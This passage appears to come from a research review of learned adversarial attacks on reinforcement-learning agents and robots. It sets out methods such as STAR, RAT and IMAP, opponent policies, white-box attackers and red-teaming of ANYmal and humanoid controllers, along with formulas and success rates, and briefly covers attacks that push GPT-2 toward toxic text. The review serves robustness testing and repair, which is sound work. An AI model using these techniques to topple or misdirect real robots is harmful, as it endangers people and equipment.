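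An attacker can also choose which sensor readings to change. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a wheeled robot that reached its goal when they spread the changes evenly over its sensors, but failed when they concentrated the same budget on its forward-facing sensors. Their attack, STAR, takes the direction of each change from the victim's gradient, as FGSM does, then uses reinforcement learning to choose which readings get most of the budget.

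STAR was tested in simulation on two commercial four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. It cut Aliengo's average reward per step by 33.9%, compared with 25.5% for 20-step PGD and 1.5% for random noise. The paper reports a 45.4% drop for ANYmal, but this divides by Aliengo's unattacked reward. ANYmal's own reward fell from 1.141 to 0.714, a drop of 37.4%, compared with 29.5% for PGD.

At 100 control steps per second, the unattacked ANYmal fell about once every 40 seconds of walking, and under STAR about once every 1.3 seconds. Aliengo was already unsteady without an attack, falling once every 2.2 seconds, and STAR shortened that to 0.7 seconds. Zhang, Duan and colleagues compared STAR only with random noise and with gradient methods that do not plan, so the results support learning where to use the attack budget but don't establish that STAR is stronger than SA-RL or PA-AD.

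Budgets are hard to compare across papers because papers measure the size of the changes differently. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the combined length of all the changes (the square root of the sum of their squares), while most of the work above limits each change separately. With 100 readings, a limit of 0.1 on each allows a combined length of up to 1, so the same ε can describe attackers of very different power.

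### Changing the action instead

An attacker with access to the motors can alter the victim's commands instead of its observations. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two standard models of this attack. In one, the attacker's action replaces the victim's with a fixed probability. In the other, the robot carries out a blend of the two, such as 90% of the victim's torque plus 10% of the attacker's. Sun and colleagues point out that input and action attacks both effectively replace the victim's policy with a worse one, so a director trained for one type of attack can also direct the other.

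The victim can correct for an action attack, however, because its observations remain accurate. If the attack pushes it left, it sees that it is too far left and steers right. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) argue in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this makes a victim harder to steer through its actions than through its observations.

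One study used reinforcement learning to train attackers to steer a simulated robot towards the attacker's chosen goal. The attacker earned reward for getting the robot closer to that goal and lost reward whenever the robot reached its own goal. The simplest robot reached the attacker's goal 11.1 times per 1,000-step episode and its own 0.8 times. For a simulated car, which is harder to control, the figures were 5.5 and 4.7.

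These attackers received only the victim's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal. Attackers that also received the victim's observations did worse, reaching their goal 6.2 times with the simple robot and 1.5 times with the car. This is probably a training failure, since with the simple robot only two of the five attackers given the observations learned to do well, compared with four of the other five. A motor already at full power can't go further in that direction, and Lee and colleagues also found that victims that often used their most extreme commands were harder to push.

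Planning also matters. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on drones, describes earlier work on action attacks limited in both size and timing. That work compared attackers that treat each step independently with attackers that plan several steps ahead using a model of the agent's dynamics.

### Steering the victim towards a chosen behaviour

A low return can mean a harmless failure or a dangerous one. Bai, Liu and colleagues, in *RAT* (2025), give the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attacker that minimises return may just keep the robot away from the coins, while a safety tester wants to know whether false readings could drive it into the bomb.

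*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) splits the task into two stages. The attacker first trains a policy that behaves badly, then alters the victim's observations so that the victim imitates it. RAT extends this to behaviour that is hard to specify with a formula. A teacher compares pairs of short clips and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. RAT learns a reward from these comparisons and uses it to train an *intention policy* that carries out the behaviour. The attacker learns to falsify observations so that the victim's action probabilities match those of the intention policy. A third component gives more weight to the moments that matter most.

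The victims were simulated robot arms, each trained for one task. In the first test, RAT had to make the arm bring an object to within 5 centimetres of a wrong location, and it succeeded in 72.5% to 91% of episodes, depending on the task. In the second test, it had to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it, and it succeeded in 92% to 99%. When Bai and colleagues removed the intention policy, which gives the attacker a demonstration to copy, success at one drawer task fell from 99.1% to 21.7%, so most of the attack's success on that task came from the demonstration.

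The teacher was a script that always gave the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well RAT would work with human judgements, which are less consistent. When Bai and colleagues gave SA-RL the true reward for the target behaviour, it did better than RAT on one of the eight tasks, with 99% against 72.5%. PA-AD, the strongest attack in most of the walking tests, reached at most 4.5% in the wrong-location test even with that reward. A ranking of attacks from one set of tasks may not hold for another, and a tester who relies on a single attack could badly overestimate an agent's robustness.

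An attack can also make an agent less safe without lowering its return. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that must keep a separate safety cost low while they collect reward. The attacks it compares include one that raises the predicted safety cost and one that raises the predicted reward. Raising the predicted reward can be dangerous because a vehicle drawn towards reward may take a short cut through a hazard. A monitor that tracked only the return would not detect the problem.

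### Is it realistic to falsify sensor data?

Newer attacks need less knowledge of the victim, but they still face the 2019 objection by Gleave and colleagues that real attackers can seldom edit observations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) prepares its attack from recordings of safe runs, without the victim's weights or gradients and without extra queries. The attacker must still read each observation and replace it before the victim receives it. An intruder with that much control over a robot has little reason to keep the changes within ε, unless larger ones would trigger an alarm.

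The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives a better interpretation of the budget, as a limit on ordinary sensor error. A car's satellite positioning may place it a few metres from its true position, and a policy that ignores this can drive into a wall. If the sensor's error never exceeds ε, the attacker could have chosen any error that occurs. The car's expected return with the real sensor therefore cannot be lower than the worst-case return under attack.

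That reasoning is sound, but the worst-case return may be far below anything that happens in practice. Random noise reduced Ant's return by about 7%, while SA-RL made it negative. Noise did more damage to Hopper and Walker, cutting their returns by about a third. Some real faults are probably worse than noise, because a badly calibrated sensor keeps erring in the same direction and its errors don't cancel out. A trained attacker may also miss the worst case, so the victim's return under attack may be higher than the worst-case return.

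ε must also match the real sensor's error. The robot experiments apply ε to rescaled readings, so a value of 0.15 corresponds to a different number of degrees or metres per second for each reading. A developer would have to convert it back to those units and compare it with the error measured on the real robot. For images, the smallest values of ε don't correspond to anything physical. PA-AD's changes to Pong frames, like the smallest changes Huang and colleagues used, would be lost if the frame were saved as an ordinary image.

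## How do attackers find weaknesses that ordinary training misses?

When an agent keeps walking under attack, the test result looks the same whether the agent is robust or the attacker searched badly.

The search is hard because an attacker often learns only whether the victim succeeded in each episode, and early in training the result is almost always the same. Suppose an untrained attacker makes the victim fail once in 1,000 episodes and updates its policy after every 50. About 95% of its first updates will then include no failures, and PPO cannot learn how to cause failures from a batch in which every episode ended the same way.

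Attackers usually explore by adding random noise to each of their actions, which Zheng and colleagues call "dithering". The noise at one step is unrelated to the noise at the next, so a standing blocker twitches but is unlikely to lie down and stay there. The attacker can also settle on a trick too early. Once a trick works fairly often, training makes the attacker use it more, which leaves fewer chances to discover a better one.

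### Rewarding the attacker for exploring

Zheng and colleagues designed IMAP (Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy) to search more widely for weaknesses. Like SA-RL, it trains the attacker with PPO, but it adds a bonus for exploring. The method works for both input attacks and opponent attacks.

IMAP's threat model is stricter than SA-RL's, because the attacker cannot see the victim's training reward. A deployed agent needs only its policy network, so an outsider would rarely have the reward formula from its training. The attacker instead uses a *surrogate reward*, which is 1 if the victim succeeds, for example by running far enough or winning the game, and 0 otherwise. Its basic objective, J_AP, is the victim's expected success with the sign reversed. IMAP maximises

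J_AP + τ J_I

where J_I is the exploration bonus and τ is its weight.

The paper tests four bonuses, one at a time. In the table, d(s) is how often state s occurs with the current attacker, and ρ(s) is the sum of d(s) over every version of the attacker so far.

| Bonus | J_I | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | −Σ d(s) ln d(s) | Spreading time evenly over many states |
| Policy coverage | −Σ ρ(s) ln ρ(s) | Reaching states that earlier versions rarely reached |
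| Risk | −Σ d(s) ‖s_v − s†‖ | Keeping the victim's state s_v close to a chosen bad state s† |
| Divergence | Σ d(s) KL(π_α, π_m) | Acting differently from earlier versions |

Suppose a robot moves around a map with four rooms. An attacker that always keeps it in one room has a state coverage of 0, while one that spreads the robot's time evenly over all four scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39. But the second attacker can keep getting that score by repeating the same tour. Policy coverage also depends on where earlier versions of the attacker drove the robot. If they mostly kept it in two rooms, the current version scores higher by driving it into the other two.

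Zheng and colleagues use the victim's starting state as the target for the risk bonus because every failed episode passes through it. Successful episodes do too, but a robot that stays near its starting state makes no progress. The divergence bonus uses KL divergence to measure how much the attacker's current action probabilities differ from those of a second network, π_m, which learns to imitate earlier versions of the attacker.

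Robot states are continuous, so the attacker cannot count its visits to each one. IMAP estimates how crowded a state's neighbourhood is:

d(s) ≈ 1 / ‖s − s_K‖

Differentiating the coverage formula gives each state s a bonus of ln ‖s − s_K‖, up to an additive constant, where s_K is the K-th closest recorded state to s. The recorded states come from the latest batch for state coverage and from all batches so far for policy coverage. A state whose K-th neighbour is ten times further away gets a bonus about 2.3 larger.

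### Keeping the bonus under control

An attacker can become so absorbed in exploring that it stops hurting the victim. IMAP has an optional rule to prevent this, based on the constraint that no update should make the attack less successful. A penalty λ starts at 0, cannot go below 0, and changes after each update:

λ_new = λ_old − η (J_AP,new − J_AP,old), with τ = 1 / (1 + λ)

This is a Lagrangian method, which turns a constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight. When the attack becomes less successful, λ rises and the bonus counts for less. For example, if η = 5 and the attacker's success rate drops from its previous best of 40% to 30%, λ rises from 0 to 0.5 and τ falls from 1 to 0.67. Zheng and colleagues describe a shift from exploring to attacking as λ grows during training, but the rule also restores the bonus whenever the attack recovers.

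The rule for fading the risk bonus has mixed results. In a four-room maze task, adding the rule cut the victim's score from 0.74 with the bonus alone to 0.22, where a score near 1 means the victim nearly always succeeds. In a two-legged walking task, the bonus alone cut the score to −0.04, but adding the rule left it at 0.80. Fading the bonus helps if the bonus distracts the attacker, but it can ruin an attack that depends on the bonus.

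### How much did exploring help?

The paper's main results for input attacks are for agents trained with WocaR, a defence that tries to raise an agent's worst-case return. The abstract mentions four tasks, but the results for WocaR cover three:

| Robot | No attack | SA-RL | Best IMAP attack | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 1,850 | 1,646 | Policy coverage |
| Walker | 4,156 | 2,871 | 2,740 | Risk |
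| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,257 | 3,734 | State coverage |

Zheng and colleagues report that IMAP cut these agents' returns by 54.6%, 34.1% and 38.1%, but SA-RL cut them by 48.8%, 30.9% and 29.4%, so exploration added between 3 and 9 percentage points. The paper illustrates IMAP's advantage with the WocaR Walker, which crouches for stability. In the pictured episodes, IMAP topples it and SA-RL does not. However, the robot's average returns under the two attacks differ by only 131 points, and the standard deviation under each is more than 1,150.

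IMAP did better than SA-RL against 15 of 22 victims and tied on three, but this count compares the best of four IMAP attacks with a single SA-RL attack. If all five attacks were equally good, one of the four IMAP attacks would do best on about 80% of the 19 victims without a tie. IMAP did better on 79% of them, so the count is no evidence that exploration helps.

Policy coverage alone provides better evidence. It did better than SA-RL against 13 victims, equally well against two and worse against seven. It never did worse by more than 70 points, and its largest advantage was 855 points, against a Walker trained to react little to small input changes. SA-RL cut this robot's return by 12%, from 4,487 to 3,927, while policy coverage cut it by 32%, to 3,072. A developer who ran only SA-RL would have thought the robot quite robust. The risk bonus, however, did worse than SA-RL on average for all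 four types of robot.

The standard deviations are large. For that Walker, the standard deviation was 162 under SA-RL and 1,304 under policy coverage, which suggests that the stronger attack made the robot fall in some episodes and had little effect in others. These figures measure variation between episodes, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much the result would change if the attacker trained again. Zheng and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to PPO's noisy estimates.

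Exploration helped more in nine tasks where the victim's own reward depends on reaching a goal. The table shows the victim's average score in five of them, without the rule that fades the bonus:

| Task | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
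| Ant in four rooms | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Robot arm reaching | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

No single bonus works best in every environment. The risk bonus made the Walker fail after 500,000 training steps, a tenth of the budget, but had no effect on the HalfCheetah or the humanoid. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with policy coverage and then trying the others separately, since combined bonuses may conflict.

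Exploration does not always make up for knowing less about the victim. Against the undefended Ant, the best IMAP attack reduced the victim's return to 188, and SA-RL, rerun with the surrogate reward, reduced it to 351. When Zhang and colleagues gave SA-RL the victim's true reward, it reduced the return to −872. This may be partly because an attacker rewarded only for the victim's failure gains nothing extra by making the victim walk backwards.

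### Is 84% a record?

In opponent attacks, IMAP's most prominent result is a success rate of 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass, which it achieved with policy coverage and the fading rule. The paper calls this the state of the art and compares it with 59.64% for a rerun of the 2019 attack by Gleave and colleagues. The original score was 86%. The table sets these figures beside the earlier reruns:

| Group | 2019 attack | Group's own later attack |
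|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 86% | |
| Wu and colleagues | about 50% | about 60% |
| Guo and colleagues | 52% | 74% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 59.64% | 83.91% |

Much of the gap between 86% and 59.64% probably comes from how each group chose its figure. The 86% is the best of five runs, whereas Wu and colleagues averaged eight runs with different starting states, to which they attribute their lower figure. They kept the original PPO settings, as did Guo and colleagues, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation. Both figures use the same scoring rule, so that does not explain the gap either.

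The comparison does show that exploration raised the attacker's success rate by 24 percentage points in one experiment. IMAP's coverage bonus for opponent attacks rewards variety in both the attacker's own states and the victim's. When Zheng and colleagues removed the reward for variety in the victim's states, success fell to 60%, about the same as without any bonus. The attacker had to look for new ways to affect the runner, not just try many postures.

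The comparison does not show that IMAP is stronger than the 2019 attack at its best. A fair test would train both attacks the same number of times and compare their best and average results. Exploration may make a good attack easier to find, which would still be useful to a developer who can do only a few runs. The same caution applies to the Kick and Defend results. IMAP raised the goalkeeper's success from 47.02% to 56.96%, whereas the best 2019 adversary had reached 93%, possibly against a different kicker.

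The two attacks also behaved differently. The rerun's blocker collapsed and let the runner pass, while IMAP's blocker moved to intercept the runner and made it fall. Zheng and colleagues call this a more natural blocking skill, so IMAP may owe some of its success to good blocking rather than to an unusual weakness in the runner. Hiding the blocker's position from the runner, as in the 2019 experiment, would help to distinguish these explanations.

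New input attacks can also look stronger than they are when they are compared with weak versions of older ones. *CIVA* (2026), which proposes attacks on agents that use visual world models, describes its PA-AD baseline as a single policy that outputs the whole change to the observation. The original PA-AD uses a separate director and actor. If the code matches the description, the baseline is closer to SA-RL, which was much weaker than PA-AD in Pong.

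### Learning when the victim is paying attention

An attacker can also search more efficiently by predicting how the victim will react. The attacker in Wu and colleagues can see the victim's observations and actions but not its weights. During the attack, it trains one network to imitate the victim's policy and another to predict what the victim will observe next. With these *surrogate models*, it can estimate how a change in its own behaviour would affect the victim's next action. The training objective gets an extra term:

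‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖

Here a and o are the victim's next action and observation in the recorded game, and â and ô are the predicted action and observation if the attacker acts differently. The term rewards the attacker for causing a large change in the victim's action through a small change in the victim's observation.

The weight on this term increases at steps where the victim's action depends more strongly on what it observes of the attacker, as estimated from the imitation network's gradients. This timing produced the improvement. In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won about 60% of games with the timed weight, about 50% with a constant weight, and about 40% with a random weight. The constant-weight result was no better than the rerun of the 2019 attack. The timed version also reached a 50% win rate in 11 million training steps, compared with 20 million for the original method.

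*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues this approach. It looks for critical states, where a poor action harms the victim most, and uses a large language model to design the attacker's reward. The attacker also has access to the victim's observations, which an outside opponent often would not have.

### When winning and doing harm are different goals

The attacker's reward can misdirect the search for weaknesses. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stops the runner gets 1,000 points if it stays upright and 0 if it falls, while a blocker that fails loses 1,000. The runner gets 1,000 for finishing and loses 1,000 if the blocker stops it. A blocker trained on its own points therefore gains 1,000 by stopping the runner and another 1,000 by staying upright, so half of its incentive has nothing to do with harming the runner.

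Guo and colleagues train the attacker to maximise its own expected reward minus the victim's. A blocker that stops the runner but falls then scores 0 − (−1,000) = 1,000. It scores 2,000 if it also stays upright and −2,000 if the runner gets through, so stopping the runner is worth three times as much as standing. The method requires the victim's reward at every step, which they argue an opponent can often infer from events in the game. It brings no benefit in a strictly zero-sum game, because subtracting the victim's reward only doubles the attacker's.

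The biggest improvement came in the strategy game StarCraft II, where players also earn intermediate rewards that may do little to hurt the opponent. Guo and colleagues first trained a victim agent that beat all of the game's built-in bots more than 94% of the time. Their attacker won 98% of games against it, compared with 31% for the 2019 method.

The new attacker probably won mainly by playing StarCraft better, or by using a plan that the victim could not counter even with its view intact, rather than by confusing the victim. When the researchers hid the attacker from the victim, the victim won or drew only 24% of games, up from 2%. The blinded victim could still play well, since it won or drew 98% of games against the attacker trained with the 2019 method.

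Attacks on cooperative teams need a similar check. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses an earlier attack that takes control of one team member to mislead the rest, but the team might fail just because it has lost a useful member. In the paper's experiments, making one member act at random sharply raised the failure rate, so an attack of this kind is evidence of manipulation only if it does more damage than a random teammate.

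### Reading the victim's network

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) used a simulated football game to test how much an attacker gains from access to the victim's internal information. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, then trained four types of attacker against them. The first type saw only the game. At every step, the second also received the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of future reward, the third also received the activations of the victim's last hidden layer, and the fourth received all of these.

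The action probabilities show the attacker what the victim is likely to do next. The victim's reward estimate, with its sign reversed, is roughly the estimate the attacker would otherwise have to learn. All three white-box attackers did significantly better than the black-box one. The two that had access to the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker did after 50 million.

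In principle, a black-box attacker could learn to do as well as one that sees the victim's activations and action probabilities. The victim's network computes both from the game state, which both players observe. The extra inputs therefore save the attacker from having to infer this information, but they don't make a better strategy possible. The black-box attacker still did worse after 50 million steps, which suggests that its search had missed weaknesses it could have found.

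The benefit was smaller in a test on GPT-2, an early language model, where the attacker altered the model's internal activations to make it produce toxic text. White-box attackers learned faster, but black-box attackers had caught up by the end. The evidence that training against white-box attackers makes agents more robust is weaker still. *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, reported a benefit in two simulated robots, but the later paper found no clear improvement over black-box training in HalfCheetah. Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors may need white-box access, because an auditor with a limited number of trials could pass an agent that its own developers could break.

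## What have learned attackers revealed about robots?

Nearly all the robots in the experiments so far were simulated, and most had simplified bodies built for research. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a controller that had rarely failed in the real world. It runs on ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms. Team CERBERUS used the controller in winning the Subterranean Challenge, a competition in real underground environments organised by DARPA, a US military research agency. The controller had trained under random noise and pushes.

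The controller is a neural network that takes input from the robot's joints, its orientation and 208 measurements of ground height, and it has memory that persists from step to step. Shi and colleagues also tried their method on a much simpler walking controller without ground-height measurements or memory.

### Limiting the attacker to plausible disturbances

An attacker that could push ANYmal with a force of 10,000 newtons would reveal nothing useful about the controller. Shi and colleagues restricted theirs to disturbances that a robot might meet at work. Against the competition controller, it had three channels:

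| Channel | What the attacker sets | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | The speed and turning rate the robot is told to follow | ±0.5 m/s, ±0.5 rad/s |
| Orientation estimate | An error in roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| Pushes | Forces on the feet | ±15 newtons |

The attacker could change each value by at most a tenth of that value's limit every 0.02 seconds, so it needed at least 0.2 seconds to increase an orientation error from zero to 3 degrees.

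The 3-degree limit is close to the robot's real sensor error. ANYmal estimates its orientation partly from an inertial sensor, and when the researchers compared this estimate with motion-capture data on a flat indoor floor, the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. The researchers did not let the attacker falsify joint sensor readings, because modern joint sensors are nearly exact. The pushes on the feet imitate stumbles and slips, and 15 newtons is about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram object.

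The attacker receives the same observations as the controller and trains with PPO. It does not need the controller's weights or its training reward.

### Why rewarding bad walking does not cause falls

At every step until the robot fails, the attacker receives the reward

−1 + c₁g + c₂(ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σ_j max(0, |τ_j| / τ_max,j − 1)

The −1 encourages the attacker to make the robot fail quickly. g is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over. The body rolls and pitches at speeds ω_x and ω_y, and the last term measures how far each joint's torque τ_j exceeds its limit. These three extra terms give the attacker something to learn from before it causes its first fall.

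When Shi and colleagues trained an attacker on the victim's reward with the sign reversed, as SA-RL does, the attacker did not learn to topple the robot. A walking robot's reward mostly depends on details such as how closely it follows the commanded speed, how high it lifts its feet and how much torque it uses. A fall also ends the episode, so the attacker receives no further reward.

Suppose an attack makes the robot walk so badly that it loses half a point per step. An attacker whose reward is the negative of the robot's then does best by keeping the robot on its feet, because the attacker gets 50 points if the robot stumbles for 100 steps but only 5 if it falls after ten.

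Removing the −1 from the proposed reward also prevented the attacker from causing falls. The attacker still succeeded without the terms for tilting and shaking, or without the torque term, but training took 650 or 720 iterations instead of 240.

Attackers trained without further restrictions tend to switch abruptly between the largest positive and negative values. Real orientation errors drift more smoothly, so Shi and colleagues subtracted a smoothness penalty from the training objective:

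λ · ‖θ₁‖∞ · ‖θ₂‖∞ · …

Here θᵢ contains the weights of the attacker's i-th layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product of the layers' norms limits how much the attacker's output can change per unit change in its input. If the product is 2 and the input changes by 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2.

### What brought the robot down

In simulation, the simpler controller walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while the attacker pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. Shi and colleagues compared the attacker with four standard tests within the same limits:

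- a constant push of random size and direction
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned attacker succeeded every time. The absence of falls is good evidence that random pushes of this kind topple the robot less than about 0.3% of the time, but it is very weak evidence about pushes timed to the robot's stride.

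The competition controller was harder to defeat. The attacker never made it fall using sensor errors, bad commands or pushes alone, but succeeded when it combined any two. An engineer who tested each one separately, within these limits, could therefore have approved a controller that fails when two coincide. Shi and colleagues observe that real-world failures of well-developed controllers often have several causes.

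Stronger pushes alone can make a robot's controller fail. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) used a learned attacker that could push with up to 50 newtons anywhere on the torso of a simulated Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot. The robot's ordinary controller kept the torso safely off the ground in only 16% of runs.

Shi and colleagues also attacked the real ANYmal, using false orientation readings and malicious commands. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, as it had in simulation. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, it stayed up both in simulation and in reality. This agreement is good evidence that the weakness found in simulation was real. It doesn't show that errors of up to 2 degrees are safe, because an attacker trained with that limit from the start might have found a different sequence that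 worked.

The hardware test was narrower than the simulated ones. The researchers left out pushes because they could not reproduce them accurately on the real robot. They tested only on flat ground for safety and stopped the robot before it hit the floor.

On stairs, the simulated attacker turned the robot towards the edge of a step and then used the step to trip it. It attacked without turning the robot first on flat ground, so testing only on level floors would miss this tactic.

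No one knows how often such a fall would happen by accident. Shi and colleagues call the risk "non-negligible" because errors of almost 3 degrees occur in practice. Their measurements support the size of the errors, but the attacker also chose when each error occurred and combined it with harmful commands. The measurements don't show how often real errors follow such a harmful sequence.

Controllers that don't use neural networks can also have this weakness. In simulation, the same method toppled a Unitree A1 robot that used model predictive control, a conventional technique that repeatedly plans the next movements with a physical model of the robot.

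### Could people have found the same weakness?

Engineers often look for faults by pushing a robot and watching what happens. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to do this to a simulated robot running the simpler controller. After learning the controls, each volunteer had five minutes to topple the robot with joysticks. They could push it with up to 100 newtons along each axis and override its sideways speed and turning rate.

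Three volunteers made the robot fall, with average times of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.38 seconds for a learned attacker. The attacker also made the robot roll over faster, at 5.04 radians per second, compared with at most 2.80 for the volunteers.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers hid the joint readings from this attacker and let it change its output only five times per second. It still had far more practice than the volunteers. The result shows that a trained attacker can easily exploit a weakness that a person would struggle to find in a short test, but an experienced engineer with a week to try might do much better than three in 100.

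### Repairing the controller

To repair the competition controller, Shi and colleagues resumed its training in simulation, with a 5% chance that the robot would face the learned attacker instead of random disturbances. This attacker used all three channels. The researchers kept the chance of an attack low because a robot that faces too many attacks can become overcautious.

The repair did little harm to ordinary performance. On four types of terrain, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by at most 0.008 metres per second. Average joint torque rose by up to 0.42 newton-metres on two of them and fell on the other two.

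Shi and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired controller. The attacker failed using orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, in simulation and on the real robot, even while an operator also pushed the robot. The repaired controller also coped better with a slippery wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the robot quickly lost its balance under the original controller.

Their experiments with the simpler controller show why a repaired controller needs to be tested against a new attacker. The first attacker could push the robot towards only one side, and the researchers repaired the controller against it. A new attacker that could push towards either side toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing it towards the side the first attacker could not.

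Each training run tends to settle on one kind of attack, so a single failed re-attack can miss other weaknesses. By changing the weights in the attacker's reward, Shi and colleagues produced attackers that made the robot hit its own leg with its body or overload a knee motor. They did not attack the 208 ground-height measurements.

### Attacking a humanoid only at critical moments

Two-legged robots have less margin for error, particularly when they climb or dance. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker against two controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. One controller walked over uneven terrain using a laser scanner, and the other imitated recorded human movements.

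This attacker could do more than the one used on ANYmal. It could falsify the robot's sensor readings and terrain map, alter its motor commands and change the strength of its joints. At each step it chose whether to attack, and it received a penalty λ for each attack. Like the attacker in Guo and colleagues, it maximised its own expected reward minus the victim's. It earned reward when the robot fell or moved unstably.

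The penalty made the attacker selective. It did not attack the robot on flat ground, but attacked a few times as the robot prepared to climb stairs, which was enough to make the robot fall. The attacker struck more often on difficult terrain than easy terrain, and more often during dances than simple walking.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared the learned attacker with random disturbances of the same types and within the same limits. The table shows how often the robot completed its task in simulation:

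| How the controller trained | Random disturbances | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Without disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| With random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Against the learned attacker | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Training with random disturbances helped against random disturbances but gave no measurable protection from the attacker. The 95.7% figure calls for more caution because the controller and attacker trained in alternation. This gave the controller plenty of practice against this type of attack, and a newly trained attacker might do better.

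An attacker that struck at every step was stronger but less useful for training. Controllers trained against it became so cautious that they performed worse in undisturbed conditions than those trained with random disturbances. Setting the penalty for striking too high also hurt training, because the attacker then struck too rarely for the controller to learn much.

The researchers tested whether the training helped the real G1 with ordinary difficulties, but they did not attack it. They made 20 attempts with each controller on each of five surfaces. The controller trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts, and the one trained against the attacker in 90. The largest gain was on stairs, from 45% to 85%. In a 48-second dance, the robot lost its balance after 26 seconds with the first controller and finished with the second. These results suggest that the attacker exposed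 weaknesses that matter even without an attack, although they don't show that the real robot would withstand one.

### Drones and small aircraft

Learned attackers have a smaller advantage over simple disturbances in some flight experiments. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the attacker chose errors in the aerodynamic model of a small aircraft. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials for each combination of controller and type of error. A learned controller trained against such an attacker strayed from its path by at most 6.50 metres on average under random errors and 8.02 metres under the attacker's errors. For a conventional controller, the figures were 9.90 and 12.12 metres.

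The attacker increased the largest deviation by a little over a fifth in both cases. The errors it chose oscillated more as the aircraft came out of a turn, possibly because the controllers were more vulnerable during the change of direction.

A jammer attacks a drone by choosing when to block its signals, and does not need to falsify any readings. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trained a jammer against a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, moving in two dimensions. The learned jammer, a periodic jammer and a simple greedy rule all made the drone fail in every run, but they differed in the jamming time to failure. It was 0.47 to 0.68 seconds for the learned jammer, 0.92 for the periodic one and 1.75 to 1.86 for the greedy rule.

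The learned jammer kept its advantage when it had only noisy estimates of the drone's state, and when it had the drone's position but not its speed. An attacker on the ground might face similar limits.

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trained pursuers and evaders in simulation, then flew them on two 10-centimetre drones in 42 flights without further training. The flights show that learned opponent behaviour can carry over to physical drones, which an attack by a learned opponent outside simulation would require. They do not measure how exploitable any one controller is, because the pursuers and evaders trained against a population of opponents instead of one fixed victim.

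### Searching for scenes that a robot arm cannot handle

An attacker can target a robot arm by changing the scene instead of the arm's sensors or motors. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, trained a PPO attacker to find colours, lighting and objects that make a fixed arm controller fail. The attacker needs only recordings of the controller's successes and failures, not its weights.

Trying every scene on a real arm would be slow and risky, so the researchers first trained a network to place recorded scenes on a kind of map, where scenes with the same outcome lie close together. The attacker explores this map and earns reward when the nearest recorded scene is a failure. Straying far from the recordings lowers its reward, so the attacker is probably better at extending known failures than at discovering new kinds.

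In one test, the attacker had to predict which of two scenes would make a simulated robot arm fail, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that was given five examples. On a real UR5e arm, the attacker correctly ranked four objects by how likely they were to cause a failure, including a piece of bread that was not in its training.

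Sagar and colleagues then fine-tuned a simulated lifting controller on the failures that the attacker ranked highest, which raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%. Fine-tuning on all the known failures raised it only to 85.5% and used about seven times as much data. Here the attacker was most useful for deciding which failures to fix first.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Many newer robot arms use a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. An attacker can exploit either input. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) classifies several attacks on these models as adversarial policies, alongside SA-RL.

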